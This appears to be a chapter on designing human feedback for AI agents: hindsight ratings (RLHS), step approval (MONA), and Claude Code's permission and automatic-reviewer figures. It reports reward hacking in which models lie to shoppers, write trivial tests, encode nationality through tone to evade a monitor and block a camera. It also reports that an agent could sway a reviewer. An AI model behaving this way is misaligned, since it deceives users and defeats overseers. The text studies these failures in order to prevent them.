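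Software can also prompt a person to reconsider an answer. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried training several reward models on reliable answers, then prompting the person to check any new answer that differed sharply from the models' predictions. In a preliminary test, this caught obvious slips. It could also discourage a person from giving a correct answer that the models hadn't learned to predict.

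### Rating after the consequences

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

The main test used a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one cost $800, the benefit was 0.8.

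Suppose the customer needs an 8K television and none of the three available has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer is disappointed, buys nothing and gets a payoff of 0. If it falsely claims that one of them has 8K, it receives a better rating at the end of the conversation, but the customer buys the television and gets a payoff of −1. The honest answer receives the higher rating if the customer rates the chatbot after learning the truth.

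A large language model played the customer, judged the chatbots and simulated the outcomes. The researchers used its comparisons to train smaller models. When it rated the chatbots immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. When it rated them after the simulated outcomes, both rose and the benefit became positive. Chatbots trained with these hindsight ratings also did better on tests of truthfulness unrelated to shopping. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight improved both benefit and satisfaction in a separate study with human participants.

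The simulator can be useful even when it is inaccurate. It predicts the outcome without access to the conversation, so a false claim about 8K can't make the simulated television better. But the chatbot could still learn to exploit a consistent error. If the simulator always overestimated how long one brand lasts, training would reward the chatbot for recommending that brand.

Waiting for real consequences would avoid this problem, but it would slow training down and expose people to bad advice. Waiting can also make the verdict noisier, because a good recommendation sometimes turns out badly by chance. It works only if the evaluator can recognise a good outcome. Asking the user to rate the papers a month later won't help if nobody ever checks the budget figure.

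### Approving each step in advance

Rating an agent on later results gives it a reason to influence them, and some ways of doing so are hard to notice. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) suggest giving approval earlier. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, meaning that the training is short-sighted but the person giving approval is not.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on its immediate reward, *r*₁, and on the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval *a*₁, a judgement made without seeing the results:

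*r*₁ + *a*₁.

An overseer gives a step a high *a*₁ if it looks useful for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee. TAMER similarly relied on its trainer's foresight. Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, MONA is designed to change it by leaving out later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward first for correct tests and then for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, so that a useless program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on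 separate, thorough tests. Both methods scored each step the same way, but MONA didn't reward the test-writing step for the program's later success.

In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone instead, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

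When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, which confirms that it was using the hidden information. The MONA model's score barely changed. It was roughly the best possible without using nationality, but lower than the cheating model's score.

The third setting was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Each block in the hole added 1 point, and each move subtracted 0.01. The agent could get both blocks into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera. Ignoring any discount for delay, this increased the total score as long as it took fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA did not.

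The grid also shows why approval has to be accurate. The researchers computed approvals from a policy known to behave well and added random errors. When the errors were large, a fully short-sighted agent often failed. Training the agent to optimise over a few steps restored good performance, but optimising over too many brought the cheating back.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the computed approvals with learned ones. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval led to none. Heath's best learned approval model also prevented all observed cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, too rarely to be of much use. These were small pilot runs, so longer training might improve the result.

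MONA also gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattery or writing a program that just stores the expected test answers.

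The protection also depends on approving actions without using their results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again hid the nationality in the application's tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about hindsight ratings, including those used in RLHS.

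The warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the shopping result. The final score in the loan test was wrong because it rewarded discrimination, whereas the score in the shopping test measured what the customer wanted. Judging results in hindsight therefore makes more sense when people can recognise good results but can't predict them, while approval in advance makes more sense when people can tell which steps are good but the agent could corrupt the final check.

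### When people approve almost everything

Approving steps in advance is already part of everyday work with coding agents. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, but adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The approval rates set these limits on the information in each answer:

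| Request | Share approved | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission, earlier figure | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| Permission, August 2026 | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Plan | 61% | 0.96 bits |

One answer about a plan can carry as much information as five answers about permissions. The important measure of oversight is whether people reject dangerous commands. A high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe.

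Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. But the decline during a session suggests that repeated requests made them less attentive.

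These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a developer learns from a user's approval or rejection. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of all commands. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous falls only from 1% to 0.89%. After a rejection, it rises to 4.5%, so over 95% of rejected commands aren't dangerous. On average, each answer provides about 0.0016 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous. A reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would provide 0.081 bits, about 50 times as much.

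Training an agent on these answers would be risky. The agent would receive approval for 86% of its dangerous commands, and it would learn about something other than danger from many of the rejections. Some sessions would provide no answers, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

Anthropic's alternative is an automatic reviewer that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study, and 0.4% of harmless ones in an earlier test on real commands from Anthropic's staff. When a command is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

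If an automatic reviewer with those two rates sent only suspicious commands to a person, and one command in 100 was dangerous, the person would see about 13 requests per 1,000 commands, about nine of them dangerous. Each answer could carry up to 0.89 bits of information, and the person would have a reason to read each request. But the person would never see the 11% of dangerous commands that the reviewer missed.

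The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and a careful user may do better than the average tester. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic said at the time that using the reviewer was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. It still recommends that users review risky changes to live systems themselves.

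### When a plain verdict works better

Richer feedback often asks people about things they disagree on. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' study, two people judged pairs of driving clips. Among the pairs they both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those where at least one car had been unsafe and about 23% of those where both had been safe. A developer who adds questions about style may therefore collect more noise, even if the answers about safety are reliable.

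Extra material can also mislead the judge. Unlike a judge's reasons, which can show in training what mattered, an agent's reasons may just be good at winning approval. Anthropic's automatic reviewer doesn't see Claude's explanations or tool output, because Claude might persuade it to make a bad decision and the tool output might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that letting an agent explain a step before approval can make cheating within that step more likely.

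Giving more detailed marks also leaves users less time for checking. Suppose some sets of budget papers contain a wrong figure that takes ten minutes to find. If a user spends one minute on each of ten sets and marks five qualities, the 50 marks won't reflect that mistake. If the user spends the ten minutes checking one set against the spreadsheet, a single accept or reject shows whether that set contains it. Averaging quick marks can cancel out random errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that every quick judge misses.

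The programming experiment in *MONA* also suggests this, because thorough tests that the model hadn't written exposed its bad programs just by counting passes and failures. Farquhar and colleagues used those tests only to evaluate the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from them. No study described here compares a carefully checked pass-or-fail verdict with detailed feedback that took people the same amount of time.

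A plain verdict is easiest to justify when the result has a definite answer and the agent can't influence the check. For the office assistant, the developer could have someone compare a random sample of budget figures with the finance department's records and accept or reject each job on that basis. An invitation's tone can't be checked against a record, so separate marks or written comments would still be more useful there.
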